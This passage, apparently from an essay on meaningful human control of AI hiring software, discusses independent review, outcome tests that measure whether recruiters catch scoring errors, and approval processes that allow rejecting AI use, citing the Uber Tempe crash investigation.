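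Someone independent could also challenge the completed list. This person needs separate information, since a reviewer who uses the same faulty map will approve the same wrong building. Independent investigators have corrected an early account of blame at least once. Soon after the Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, as Elish describes, federal investigators reported faults in Uber's software as well as the driver's failure to brake in time. But they investigated only after someone had died, whereas a reviewer of the hiring system would have to start before the first round. The employer would have to pay for this review, which might delay the round.

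Outcome tests replace "the recruiter can detect errors" with a measurement of how many she detects. Boardman and McNeish expect many of their requirements to need tests with users in live or simulated conditions, but they report no trial. People can game a test just as they can game a tick box. The employer required the recruiter to find the errors in at least eight of ten files with known scoring errors, so someone who marked every file as wrong would pass. The auditor should mix the ten files with 30 correct ones and allow at most six false alarms. Someone who picked files at random would then have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

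Tests like this would also have addressed the gap that Elish found in autopilot certification, since they measure how well the person and the software work together. But they need to be repeated, because a recruiter who passes in January may have stopped reading the files by June.

None of these measures helps if the only possible result is approval. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to conclude that nobody should use AI in a given setting, but a form made up of questions about how to use it has no place for that answer. The employer could start the form by asking whether software should score applicants' faces at all. It could give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and require a new decision whenever the software or the job changes. An auditor could then ask to see the last proposal the employer turned down. If the employer has approved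 60 systems and refused none, all 60 proposals may have been good, but the auditor should ask what would lead it to refuse one.
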